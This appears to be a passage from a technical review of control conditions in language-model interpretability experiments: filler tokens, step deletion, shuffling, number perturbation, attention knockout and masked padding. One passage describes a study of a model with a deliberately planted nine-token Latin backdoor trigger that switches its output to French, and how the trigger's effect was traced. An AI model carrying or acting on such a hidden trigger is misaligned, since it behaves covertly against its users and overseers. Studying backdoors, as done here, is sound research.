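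Filler can also lower accuracy far more than deletion does. Baherwani and colleagues tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3.5-397B. Given ten worked examples and no filler, the model multiplied correctly 90.6% of the time. It scored 92.0% with dots, 11.7% with the word "pause", and 0% with animal names. The lowest scores occurred when the model wrote long replies instead of keeping to the short answer format. If the model scored 99% with written reasoning, the words in that reasoning would appear to add 7 points when compared with dots and 99 points when compared with animal names.

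The best filler for one prompt can be a poor choice for another. At one filler length, 13 of 17 kinds of filler lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication when the prompt had no worked examples, but all 17 raised it when the prompt had ten. The kinds that lowered accuracy the most without examples gave the best results with them.

A researcher should test her filler in the prompt she plans to use and check that the replies keep the right format. She should also report the score with no filler, which shows whether the filler itself helps or harms the model's performance. If the words of the reasoning seem to matter only when one kind of filler replaces them, the result probably depends on that filler.

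Even very short filler can show that a drop in accuracy isn't caused by missing content. In a training experiment, Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen3-235B reason about two questions in turn, and penalised it for including anything relevant to the second question in its reasoning about the first. After training, it answered the second question correctly 96.5% of the time. Deleting the reasoning about the first question lowered this to 94.4%, but replacing that reasoning with a single random token restored the full score. The drop therefore came from having nothing in that position, rather than from losing useful information hidden in the reasoning.

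### Removing one sentence of the reasoning

Instead of replacing the whole chain, researchers can test one step at a time, where a step is usually a sentence. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, compared four ways of doing this on five models solving mathematics problems:

- They deleted the step.
- They replaced it with "Let me think..." and added dots until it had the original number of tokens.
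- They replaced it with a paraphrase.
- They replaced the model's internal states for the step with an average of its states for the same step in ten unrelated chains.

The four methods gave similar results, and in the vast majority of cases none of them meaningfully affected whether the model reached the right answer. If deletion had reduced accuracy more than filler of the same length, the shift in position or the lost computation could have explained the difference.

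Nikankin and colleagues attribute the null results to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps when one is missing. The models could not do without reasoning, as the researchers had kept only problems on which a model without reasoning failed in at least four of five attempts.

Their measure could also have missed small effects. For each altered chain, they sampled five answers and counted how many were right, so the score could only move in steps of 20 percentage points. If losing a sentence lowered the chance of a right answer from 95% to 90%, five samples would rarely show it. They couldn't easily use the probability of the right answer instead, because a mathematical answer can take many equivalent forms.

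Deletion and filler generally changed the internal states of later steps more than paraphrases or averaged states did. This suggests that the meaning of a step affects later processing even when the answer stays the same. But a paraphrase also keeps more of the original wording than filler does, so meaning may not explain the whole difference.

In their main experiment, they deleted many steps instead of replacing them, because they feared that so much replacement text would have effects of its own. They removed steps one by one as long as the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and still assigned the remaining text a fairly high probability. The second condition guards against chains so broken that the model would never write them.

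Researchers don't need a filler control to show that a step is removable. If the model still gets the answer after the step is deleted, it needed neither the words nor the tokens, and any disruption from the deletion was too weak to matter. It is harder to show that a step's content is important, because deleting the step may have caused the model to fail by leaving it too few tokens to compute with or by making the text incoherent.

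Nikankin and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which steps to remove. On one set of problems, the best method, which used the model's internal signals, cut the reasoning GPT-OSS-20B needed to 23.0% of its steps. Removing steps in random order left 26.2%, and using another language model's ranking left 31.7%. Internal signals did better than random order in nine of ten comparisons, but only by two to four percentage points. Without the random condition, the 23.0% would have seemed much stronger evidence that the method finds the important steps.

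### When removal and shuffling have the same effect

Deleting a sentence can change many answers even when that sentence has no special importance. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and measured how often the answer changed, which they call the necessity of the steps. They also shuffled the sentences, which keeps all the words and changes only the sentence order.

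The table shows the percentage of answers that changed for five of the models. In the sentiment task, the model judges whether a film review is positive or negative.

| Model | Sentiment, sentence removed | Sentiment, shuffled | Mathematics, sentence removed | Mathematics, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 22 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 38 | 28.4 | 27 |
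| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4 | 18 | 88.7 | 91 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 91 | 87.5 | 84 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that o4-mini reasons through its steps, while GPT-5.4's steps are mostly decorative. The low figures for GPT-5.4 are good evidence that it doesn't need any particular sentence to judge a review, but the high figures for o4-mini are much harder to accept.

Shuffling the sentences in o4-mini's reasoning about a review changed its answer slightly more often than removing one sentence did, even though shuffling keeps every observation about the film. Shuffling is a larger edit, so it isn't an exact control. But o4-mini's answers do change after edits that leave all the evidence in place, and high necessity may simply reflect this sensitivity.

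The o4-mini result has a further problem. When the researchers gave the model only one sentence of its reasoning, it returned to its original answer 1.6% of the time, whereas random guessing between the two possible answers would match the original about half the time. Perhaps the altered prompts often produced no usable answer, and the analysis counted these cases as changed answers. Replacing a sentence with filler of the same length, and reporting invalid answers separately, would test this.

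Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the mathematics problems with written reasoning and 2% without it, yet removing any one sentence of the reasoning changed only 1.4% of its answers. Basu and Chakraborty tried three versions of the prompt for direct answers and found no improvement, which makes a formatting problem a less likely explanation for the 2%. The reasoning may contain several routes to the answer, or the model may mainly need the computation that the extra tokens allow. Replacing the whole chain with filler, a comparison missing from these results, would help to tell these explanations apart.

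They argue that redundancy can't explain the lowest scores. If a model had $k$ independent routes to an answer, they reason, removing a sentence could disrupt at most $1/k$ of them, so a necessity of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes. But two routes are enough to produce a necessity of zero, because removing a sentence from one leaves the other intact.

They also used shuffled reasoning as a baseline for attention, on three models and five tasks with 50 examples each. The real and shuffled versions contain the same sentences, so a difference between them can't come from the presence of a block of reasoning. The attention measure differed by 19 percentage points for a DeepSeek-R1 model on film reviews, but by between 0 and 6 points for the small Qwen3-0.6B.

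A model may attend differently to shuffled text because it is incoherent, so this control doesn't isolate the model's use of meaning. A small difference also doesn't show that the reasoning is useless. On mathematics, Qwen3-0.6B had a difference of zero, but removing a sentence changed its answer 55% of the time.

### Changing the numbers

A smaller edit changes only the numbers in a reasoning step. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) added small random amounts to the quantities in a step. This largely preserves the step's length and grammar, so the model still has about as many tokens over which to compute, and the text has no gap.

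The researchers test each step in two contexts, one with all the earlier steps intact and one with altered numbers in the earlier steps too. They then cut off the rest of the reasoning, ask for the answer immediately, and record the probability the model assigns to the answer it gave after its full reasoning.

If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities with the original and altered step in the intact context, and $q_1$ and $q_0$ are those in the altered context, their score is

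$$\text{TTS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(|p_1 - p_0| + |q_1 - q_0|\right).$$

Suppose a step checks an earlier calculation. With the earlier steps intact, altering the check lowers the probability of the answer only from 0.90 to 0.88, because the model already has the result. With the numbers in the earlier steps altered, altering the check lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.10. The True-Thinking Score (TTS) is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.50)/2, or 0.26. Testing the check only with the earlier steps intact would have missed most of its influence.

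The second context therefore reduces the problem of redundancy. It also keeps the comparison fair, since any disruption from the altered earlier steps affects both $q_1$ and $q_0$. But a wrong number misleads the model, so the score depends partly on how readily the model follows a mistake.

Most steps had low scores. On a set of competition problems, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters averaged about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. A later revision of the paper added newer models. On the MATH dataset, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative.

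That label may be too strong for early steps. The method asks for the answer immediately after the step, and early in a long solution the model may give the final answer almost no probability, whatever the step contains. A formula that the model uses 20 sentences later could then score close to zero. Later steps scored higher on average, which could be because they matter more or because of how the test ends the reasoning.

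Random noise, by contrast, raises the score, because the formula ignores the sign of each difference and chance fluctuations therefore don't cancel out. Altering numbers in steps known to be irrelevant would show how high the score goes by chance, and researchers could use that figure instead of a fixed threshold.

Zhao and colleagues check the ranking better by deleting steps. On Nemotron3-Super-120B, deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy on MATH, while deleting the highest-scoring steps lowered it quickly. Both conditions remove the same share of steps, so the amount deleted can't easily explain the difference. High-scoring steps may still be longer or more likely to state a result, and matching the deleted steps for length and position would show how much of the difference remains.

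## Blocking attention to chosen passages

When researchers mask attention to a passage, the drop in the model's performance depends on which tokens can no longer attend to it, at which layers, and where their attention goes instead.

### What happens inside an attention head

To block a passage, the experimenter sets the attention scores of its tokens to minus infinity before softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. Because $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, those tokens receive no attention, and their share goes to the other tokens. The experimenter does this for every head, layer and reading token to be cut off from the passage.

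Kukreja and colleagues write out what this does to one head. Let $a$ be the share of attention that the passage receives, $P$ the part of the head's output that comes from the passage, and $U$ the part that comes from everything else. The output is normally $P + U$. With the passage blocked, it becomes $U/(1-a)$, so the change is

$$\frac{U}{1-a} - (P + U) = -P + \frac{a}{1-a}\,U.$$

The first term is the effect of removing the passage, and the second is the effect of the extra attention on the remaining text. The second effect is why filler is matched to the passage on attention received as well as length.

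To measure the two effects separately, they put irrelevant text in front of a question and edited 20 attention heads that they had linked to the resulting loss of support for the answer. The table shows how the log-probability of the right answer changed when the irrelevant text was a paragraph of about 100 tokens. It covers the three of the five models that benefited from the combined edit.

| Edit to the heads | Mistral-7B | Pythia-6.9B | GPT-2 XL |
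|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the paragraph's contribution | −0.016 | +0.051 | +0.156 |
| Boost everything else | +0.029 | +0.013 | +0.139 |
| Both, as a block does | +0.017 | +0.064 | +0.277 |

On Mistral, removing the paragraph's contribution made the right answer slightly less likely, and the whole benefit came from the boost. On GPT-2 XL, the boost alone produced half the benefit. From the last row alone, a reader could easily conclude that all three models did better because these heads had stopped attending to the paragraph.

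A different edit avoids most of the boost. Each token has a key, which helps determine how much attention a head gives it, and a value, which supplies the content. Kukreja and colleagues replaced the keys and values of the irrelevant text with those of neutral filler of the same length. This made the right answer more likely in the same three models, while total attention to that part of the prompt changed by at most 0.005. So the irrelevant text was worse for these models than neutral filler, and a shift of attention to the rest of the prompt can't explain the difference.

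### How information gets around a block

Suppose the researcher with the Forth Bridge prompts blocks only the last token of the question, where the model predicts its answer, from attending to the bridge passage. Other tokens, such as "Bridge" in the question, can still attend to the passage, and the last token can get the year from them. Blocking more tokens leaves fewer that can carry the year this way.

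| Tokens that can't read the bridge passage | Later tokens that still can |
|---|---|
| The last token of the question | 114 |
| All 15 tokens of the question | 100 |
| Every token after the passage | None |

A block may also cover only some of the layers. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) use attention knockout, a method Geva and colleagues introduced in 2023, to stop the last token from reading chosen tokens in a window of consecutive layers, nine in their main experiments. They move the window through the model to find the depth at which blocking does the most damage, which helps show when information reaches the last token. If blocking a window does little damage, that doesn't show the model could do without the information, because the last token can still read the chosen tokens at every layer outside the window and all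 the other tokens read as usual.

Irrelevant text can do more harm through indirect routes than through direct attention from the last token. Kukreja and colleagues took the attention heads in the middle third of each model and replaced their output at the last token with their output when the prompt contained only the question. On four of the five models, this restored between 41% and 90% of the support that the right answer had lost because of the irrelevant text. On Llama-3.1-8B with a long irrelevant paragraph, it restored about 1.0 of the 1.9 points that the answer's logit had lost. Blocking the same heads from attending to the irrelevant text at the last token raised the logit by at most 0.17 on any model. Most of the harm must have reached the last token by other routes, for example through words in the question that had already attended to the irrelevant text.

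When the text is the model's own reasoning, even completely blocking attention to a sentence doesn't remove all of its influence, because later text can contain conclusions drawn from it. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) studies a model's reasoning about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first notes that the number has five digits and that four binary digits can represent each one, and then considers 20 as the answer. If we stop every later token from reading the sentence about four binary digits, the model can still read the figure 20, which it wrote while that sentence was visible. The damage from the block then measures only what the sentence adds to the conclusions already drawn from it.

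### Blocking the text before a reasoning step

Jeong and colleagues blocked attention to test whether a model needs the preceding text to begin a new step of reasoning. They collected correct solutions to mathematics and science problems from two Qwen models and a Gemma model, and had GPT-5 divide the solutions into steps of eight types, such as recalling a formula, doing arithmetic and stating the final answer. GPT-5's label matched the majority of human annotators on 76% of a sample of 84 steps.

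Each type of step left a recognisable pattern in the model's internal states. The researchers compressed these states to the seven dimensions that best separated the eight types. For each type, they then found the direction from the average of all other steps to the average of that type. The alignment score is $z \cdot d_c$, where $z$ is the compressed state at a token and $d_c$ is the direction for type $c$. For example, a high arithmetic score at the start of a step means the model's state there looks typical of arithmetic.

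They then ran the model again on the same text and blocked only the first token of a step from reading part of what came before. The effect is the score with the block minus the score without it, so a negative number means that the hidden text had helped to produce the pattern. They hid three kinds of text:

- the 30 tokens immediately before the step, which was the main test
- the whole previous step
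- a random earlier block of about the same length as the previous step.

Hiding the 30 tokens generally lowered the score most, followed by hiding the previous step and then the random block. For recall steps, however, hiding the random block lowered the score by a relatively large amount. The researchers suggest that recalling a formula may depend on the problem statement or on subgoals set much earlier. This is plausible, but we would also expect a large drop if blocking text generally disrupts recall steps. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether hiding blocks that mention the relevant quantities lowers the score more than hiding blocks that don't.

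The random block is the nearest thing to a matched filler control here, but it matches only the length of the previous step, whereas the main test always hides 30 tokens. Jeong and colleagues warn against comparing the effect size for hiding the 30 tokens with that for hiding the previous step, because the length of the hidden text and the set of usable examples both differ. They nevertheless rank all three effects by size in their appendix. They also note that the random blocks come from a much smaller and more selective sample, and they treat this test as supplementary rather than as the basis of their causal claim.

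The random block may also be farther from the step than the passage hidden in the main test. If a step begins at token 501, the main test might hide tokens 471 to 500 from it. When they are hidden in every layer, token 501 loses all access to their information, because no tokens lie in between to pass it on and earlier tokens can't attend to later ones. If the control hides a random block at tokens 301 to 340 instead, the 160 tokens after the block may carry information from it, and token 501 can attend to all of them. Hiding the random block could then do less damage even if its content mattered just as much.

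Blocking the words just before a step may also remove grammatical context for its first token, such as whether a sentence has just ended or what the next word refers to. This could disturb the model's state even if the hidden text contains no useful reasoning. To estimate this disturbance, a researcher could insert 30 tokens of irrelevant text directly before the step and compare the scores with that text visible and blocked.

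A second control matches the main test more closely. Jeong and colleagues labelled passages of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* with five functions, such as question, response and speculation, and found directions for these in the same way. They then blocked the first token of each passage from reading the previous 30 tokens. The average score rose by 0.04 (p = 0.81), while in the reasoning texts it fell by 0.44 (p < 0.0001). Both tests hid the same length of text at the same distance, so blocking the 30 preceding tokens doesn't lower every score of this kind.

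But the score for the novel had much less room to fall. The researchers measured how often a passage with a given label scored higher than a passage without it, where guessing would give 50%. Averaged over the model's layers, the figure was 94% for reasoning steps and only 55% for the novel, rising to 67% at the novel's best layer. Blocking the preceding text can hardly weaken a score that already barely reflects a passage's function, so the lack of a drop is weak evidence that blocking is harmless in itself.

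The two results also need to be compared directly, a step missing from the neuroscience papers that Nieuwenhuis and colleagues reviewed. Jeong and colleagues avoid comparing the sizes of the effects or their p-values because the two kinds of text supply different numbers of usable passages. They rely instead on the direction and consistency of the effects. The drop was significant for five of the eight types of step in the reasoning texts (all but decomposition, deduction and algebraic manipulation) and for one of the five functions in the novel.

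The experiment gives good evidence that the model's state at the start of a step depends on the text just before it, but it is much less clear how much of that dependence concerns the reasoning in the text. The alignment score also describes an internal state, so a lower score doesn't mean the model would have written a different step or reached a wrong answer.

### Suppressing one sentence for all later tokens

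Bogdan and colleagues used a much broader block: they hid one sentence at a time from every later token, in all layers and heads, and left the rest of the text unchanged. The text came from a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, which supplied one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence, close to the 30 in Jeong and colleagues' main test.

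They measured the effect on each later sentence by computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block at each token, taking its logarithm, and averaging over the sentence. The resulting table shows how strongly each sentence affects each later one, but it doesn't separate changes caused by missing information from changes caused by the block itself.

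The researchers acknowledge that the method assumes suppressing attention does not cause problematic out-of-distribution behaviour. They checked the method against a second one that hides nothing. The second method restarts the solution from a given sentence 100 times and compares solutions that keep the sentence with solutions in which the model wrote something different. If a later sentence, or one that means nearly the same, appears in 70% of the solutions that keep the original sentence and 40% of the others, the original sentence has an effect of 30 percentage points. The model writes all the text itself, so the text has no gaps.

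The two methods agreed to a limited extent. Bogdan and colleagues compared them by rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the effects in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was positive for 19 of the 20 solutions and averaged 0.20, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.27. For pairs of sentences fewer than five apart, it averaged 0.34. The researchers consider these correlations substantial, because the second method is noisy and also measures indirect effects.

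This check supports some of the differences between sentences that the block reveals, but it can't show that the block causes no generic disruption. If blocking any sentence added the same amount to every score, the order of the scores would stay the same, and so would the correlation. A correlation of 0.20 is also compatible with considerable disruption that varies from sentence to sentence. Some of the agreement could reflect distance, if both methods give stronger effects between nearby sentences.

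The share of attention each passage receives could also skew comparisons between passages. Bogdan and colleagues identified heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, and found that these heads attend most to sentences that make plans, express uncertainty or check earlier work, and very little to sentences that carry out calculations. Blocking a plan therefore shifts more of these heads' attention to the rest of the text than blocking a calculation does. This shift may account for part of the apparent influence of plans.

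The method blocks every sentence in turn, so it already produces the data for a better comparison. For each sentence that seems important, a researcher could pick several others with a similar length, position and share of attention, and subtract their average effect from its own, comparing effects on later sentences at the same distance. The other sentences probably have some real influence too, so the result would tend to understate the specific effect.

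### Matching heads instead of passages

In their main comparison, Kukreja and colleagues kept the irrelevant text the same and varied which attention heads could attend to it. They scored each head by how much it attended to the irrelevant text and how much its direct support for the right answer fell when that text was present. They call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads. Comparing these with other heads shows whether editing any 20 heads would have the same effect.

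They first restored the output that 20 intrusion heads produced when the prompt contained only the question. They did the same for 20 random heads and for three sets of matched heads. The table shows what percentage of the lost support for the right answer each edit recovered, with irrelevant prefixes of about 12 tokens.

| Heads restored | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Pythia-6.9B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
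| Intrusion heads | 24.2 | 17.9 | 57.8 | 93.0 |
| Random heads | 1.9 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Matched by layer | 6.6 | 7.1 | 9.2 | 16.0 |
| Matched by attention to the irrelevant text | 2.2 | 5.8 | 11.9 | 6.5 |
| Matched by intrusion score | 7.3 | 10.8 | 23.0 | 40.4 |

The intrusion heads had the largest effect in every column, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the control. On GPT-2 XL, it is 88 points compared with random heads and 53 compared with heads that had similar intrusion scores. The second figure is probably too low as an estimate of what the intrusion heads contribute, because heads with similar scores are likely to do some of the same work. (The fifth model, Qwen2.5-7B, doesn't fit in the table because the short prefix raised the right answer's logit instead of lowering it.)

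The experiments that block attention use control heads matched to the intrusion heads on both layer and attention to the irrelevant text. This is a strict control, because heads that attend more to a text also redistribute more attention when blocked from it. With the long paragraph on GPT-2 XL, blocking the control heads raised the log-probability of the right answer by 0.033, while the edit that reproduces the two effects of a block on the intrusion heads raised it by 0.277. In the same order, the changes were 0.025 and 0.064 on Pythia, and −0.005 and 0.017 on Mistral. The control figures have no error margins, so the smaller differences are less certain than the one on GPT-2 XL.

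These controls show that blocking other heads at the same depth that attend equally to the irrelevant text doesn't produce the same effect. Because the text is the same in every condition, they can't show whether the effect depends on the text's content. A further test therefore replaces the irrelevant text with a sentence that states the answer. Blocking the intrusion heads from reading that sentence lowered the log-probability of the answer by only 0.007 to 0.024, depending on the model, while blocking heads known for retrieving answers from the prompt lowered it by 0.075 to 0.189.

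The intrusion heads therefore contribute little to the model's use of a helpful sentence when it appears without irrelevant text. When the prompt contained both, however, blocking the heads from reading either one lowered the log-probability of the answer on Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

Blocking more heads doesn't necessarily help more. On four harder tasks, such as arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences added, blocking about ten intrusion heads that did not rank highly for retrieving answers recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. Blocking the 20 highest-scoring heads, including some that also retrieve answers, recovered only 31%. Blocking a passage in every head affects both the heads that use the text and the heads it distracts, and these effects can partly cancel out.

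### Knockouts without an equally long irrelevant passage

Endy and colleagues applied attention knockout to Mamba, a family of models that carry information forward in a running memory instead of using ordinary attention. This memory can be rewritten as a table of how much each token contributes to each later one, so they could cut a connection by setting its entry to zero. The entries don't have to add up to one, so cutting a connection doesn't increase the others as it would with softmax.

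The experiment used 672 facts, with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", that all the models in the main comparison completed correctly. It blocked the last token from reading the subject (here "Beats Music"), the words that express the relation, the first token or the last token itself. Blocking the subject in the later middle layers consistently lowered the probability of the right answer, both in Mamba and in ordinary attention models such as GPT-2. Mamba has no softmax to boost the weight of the remaining tokens, so such a boost probably doesn't explain the drop seen in both kinds of model.

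None of these four conditions hides an irrelevant passage of the same length as the subject. A subject may have several tokens, while the first-token and last-token conditions each hide only one. The relation is often longer than the subject, and the model needs it because it specifies what is being asked. The researchers also made heat maps for individual prompts by blocking one token at a time, which keeps the length of the hidden text constant. However, those maps are case studies rather than a test across all 672 facts.

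Endy and colleagues acknowledge that the knockout itself could cause any of the changes in probability. They argue that missing information is a better explanation because the damage is concentrated at particular depths. That is reasonable evidence, but generic disruption can also depend on depth. In the Llama and Mistral models they tested, blocking the first token, a typical attention sink, generally did the most damage in the final layers.

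Knockouts can also have strange side effects. In two Mamba models, blocking information flow from the last token to itself in the final layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been. The researchers found this surprising and left explaining it to future work. Such an effect makes it hard to assume that a knockout would disrupt a relevant chunk and a filler chunk equally.

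They also compared equal numbers of the memory's features, the separate signals that it carries. They ranked the features by how slowly they fade, then cut off either the slowest third or the fastest third between the subject and the last token. Removing the slow features had almost the same effect as removing all of them, while removing the fast ones had little or none. Both conditions remove the same number of features but not the same amount of information, because a signal that fades quickly has often nearly disappeared before it reaches the last token.

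In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) trace information in a similar way, but they replace tokens' vectors instead of blocking attention to them. They studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a trigger in its training data, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. As a control, they shuffled the nine tokens. They measured how strongly the model favoured French words over English ones as the difference in average logits.

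The median was −0.7 with no trigger, −0.5 with the scrambled tokens and +5.5 with the real trigger. Adding nine scrambled tokens therefore accounts for about 0.2 of the total shift of 6.2. This control matches the trigger exactly in length and vocabulary, so it shows that token order matters. But it measures the effect of adding text, and the damage from corrupting or hiding nine tokens could be quite different.

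Kulumba and colleagues compared two ways of corrupting the trigger, replacing its tokens' vectors either with random noise or with the vectors of common English words such as "the" and "of". They then restored the original internal state at the last position, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French returned. Restoring layer 3 brought back 1% of the preference after noise and 47% after common words. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the results for the two methods were within about 3 percentage points of each other.

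The researchers attribute the gap at layer 3 to the disruption that noise causes. Between layers 4 and 7, attention heads normally combine information from the trigger's tokens, and noise gives these heads meaningless input even after the last position has been restored. In six of ten outputs they inspected, noise made the model produce repeated characters, fragments of code or similar nonsense. If they had used only noise, they would have concluded that almost none of the necessary information had reached the last position by layer 3.

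In a further test, the researchers corrupted one position of the trigger at a time, from layer 28 of 32 onward. Corrupting the last position removed the preference for French, while corrupting any of the other eight did very little. The corrupted part is the same size in each case, but the positions have different roles. The model predicts the next word from the last position, so corrupting it can ruin any prediction, and the researchers report that it can produce nonsense. To separate the loss of the trigger from this general damage, they could corrupt the last position of ordinary French prompts in the same way and measure how much of the preference for French remains.

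## The dispute over whether length alone harms a model

Language models often do worse as their input gets longer. Extra text adds both length and material that can distract the model, and attention masking looks like a way to separate the two. If a researcher adds 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text to a prompt and masks them all, the model can't attend to them, so any remaining damage should come from length. Du and colleagues ran this experiment in October 2025, measured large drops in performance, and concluded that length alone hurts. Liu objects that masking itself does damage, because in another task masking text did far more harm than leaving it visible.

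### Essays, whitespace and masked tokens as padding

Du and colleagues split each problem into its evidence and its question, then inserted irrelevant text, or padding, between the two. They used four tasks:

- VarSum gives the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three of them.
- GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, here with some reasoning steps included in the evidence.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and the padding separates each question from its four options.
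- HumanEval asks the model to write a short computer program.

The researchers checked that the models could still find the evidence by asking them to recite it along with the question, and counted any deviation from the original as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as padding, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, as many as it did without padding. But its accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.2% to 39.0%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

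The essays could still have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with whitespace. They also put the whitespace before the evidence, which keeps the evidence next to the question. Finally, they masked the padding. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of padding.

| Model and task | Essays between | Whitespace between | Whitespace before | Masked padding between |
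|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
| Mistral, VarSum | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |

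Accuracy fell in every case, so Du and colleagues attribute the drop to length. But they ran each experiment only once, and Mistral's GSM8K score without padding varies between 64.2% and 70.6% across their tables, so differences of a few points between columns mean little.

If masking only removed distraction, masked padding should do no more harm than visible whitespace in the same place. Masked padding did more harm on all four tasks with Llama, by 12.6 points on GSM8K and 18.3 on HumanEval, but less harm on three of the four with Mistral. The Llama results suggest that the mask itself may disrupt the model.

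The recitation test is also less convincing than it first appears. Its prompt told the model to copy the evidence before answering, so the test shows that Llama could find the evidence when told to, but not that it did so when it answered directly. Mistral's recitation score on MMLU also fell by 28.9 points at 30,000 tokens.

As a remedy, Du and colleagues propose having the model recite the evidence and then solve the problem from a new prompt containing the recited text. On GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The new prompt is shorter, contains no essays and has the evidence next to the question, so it is unclear which of these changes helped.

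### The same filler, masked and visible

Liu first repeated the masked experiment on 1,000 MMLU questions. With 30,000 masked tokens between the question and its options, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B lost between 11 and 18 points. The loss therefore also occurs in models other than the two that Du and colleagues chose.

Liu then added a visible filler control, in which the model can read the filler that the masked condition hides. This test used the planted four-digit codes instead of MMLU. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 0.96 to 0.99 with the filler visible and 0.48 to 0.54 with it masked, depending on the kind of neutral filler.

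Let $S_0$ be the score on a short input without filler, $S_V$ the score with visible filler and $S_M$ the score with masked filler. Then

$$S_0 - S_M = (S_0 - S_V) + (S_V - S_M),$$

where $S_0 - S_V$ is the cost of adding readable filler and $S_V - S_M$ is the cost of hiding it. With random numbers as filler at 32,000 tokens, hiding the filler cost 46 points, while adding it cost nothing that Liu could measure.

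Hiding irrelevant text can therefore hurt more than leaving it in, and masked padding is not a neutral baseline for length.

### Positional gaps

Liu attributes the damage to positional gaps. In ordinary text, a token at position 32,000 can attend to thousands of nearer tokens. When a mask hides the filler, tokens in the question can attend to earlier words of the question but to nothing between it and the planted sentence, which may be thousands of positions back. Such gaps never occurred in training, so the model may handle them badly.

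Comparing the three inputs supports this explanation. The short and masked inputs contain almost the same readable tokens, but those tokens are farther apart in the masked input. In the visible input they are just as far apart, but the text between them is readable. The model did well on the short and visible inputs but worse on the masked one, so the distance and the absence of readable filler were harmful only in combination.

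The damage also grew with the gap. With random numbers as filler, accuracy under masking was 0.93 at 8,000 tokens, 0.73 at 24,000 and 0.52 at 32,000. But the effect varies between models. Masking did only 0.1 to 0.4 nats of damage to Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with a median of 1.20 nats for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens. Liu kept the first tokens of the input visible in both cases, so losing an attention sink is an unlikely cause.

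Another possible explanation is that visible filler helps the model. Filler tokens after the planted sentence can attend to the code and carry it closer to the question, much as the sheep passage can pass on the year from the bridge passage. Masking the filler also removes this route. A researcher could test this by letting the question attend to the filler but blocking the filler from attending to the planted sentence. If accuracy stayed close to 1, this route would not explain the result.

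Du and colleagues also connect the losses they measured to the positions that models encountered in training, so the two sides partly agree about the cause. They disagree about whether a loss measured with masked padding also applies to long inputs that the model can read.

A later paper with the same first author gives a theoretical reason why length alone might harm a model. *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) studies rotary positional embeddings (RoPE), a common way of representing position that makes attention between two tokens depend on their distance. The paper proves that as inputs grow, this attention no longer reliably favors nearer tokens. A token that receives a higher attention score than another at one position may also receive a lower score at a different position. The probability of either failure approaches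 one half, whatever the text contains.

This result could help explain losses on long, readable inputs. It can't by itself explain why masking lowered the score by 46 points in Liu's task, because the distance between the code and the question was the same whether the filler was visible or masked. Liu cites the paper, so it predates his criticism and is not a reply to it.

### Does the finding apply to harder tasks?

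Finding a code only requires the model to copy four digits, while most of the tasks Du and colleagues used require some reasoning. Liu also placed the code at a random depth in the filler, whereas Du and colleagues put the evidence first and the padding directly after it. The comparison of visible and masked filler at 32,000 tokens used a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, and no model in Liu's retrieval tests had more than 3 billion.

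Visible filler harmed at least one small model. OLMo-2-1B lost 0.57 nats with neutral filler at only 2,048 tokens, and its accuracy was 0.91.

Liu did run visible filler on MMLU, but only up to 4,096 tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at that length.

| Padding | Accuracy | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | – |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% | 1.6 |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% | 5.2 |
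| Whitespace, visible | 36.0% | 23.1 |

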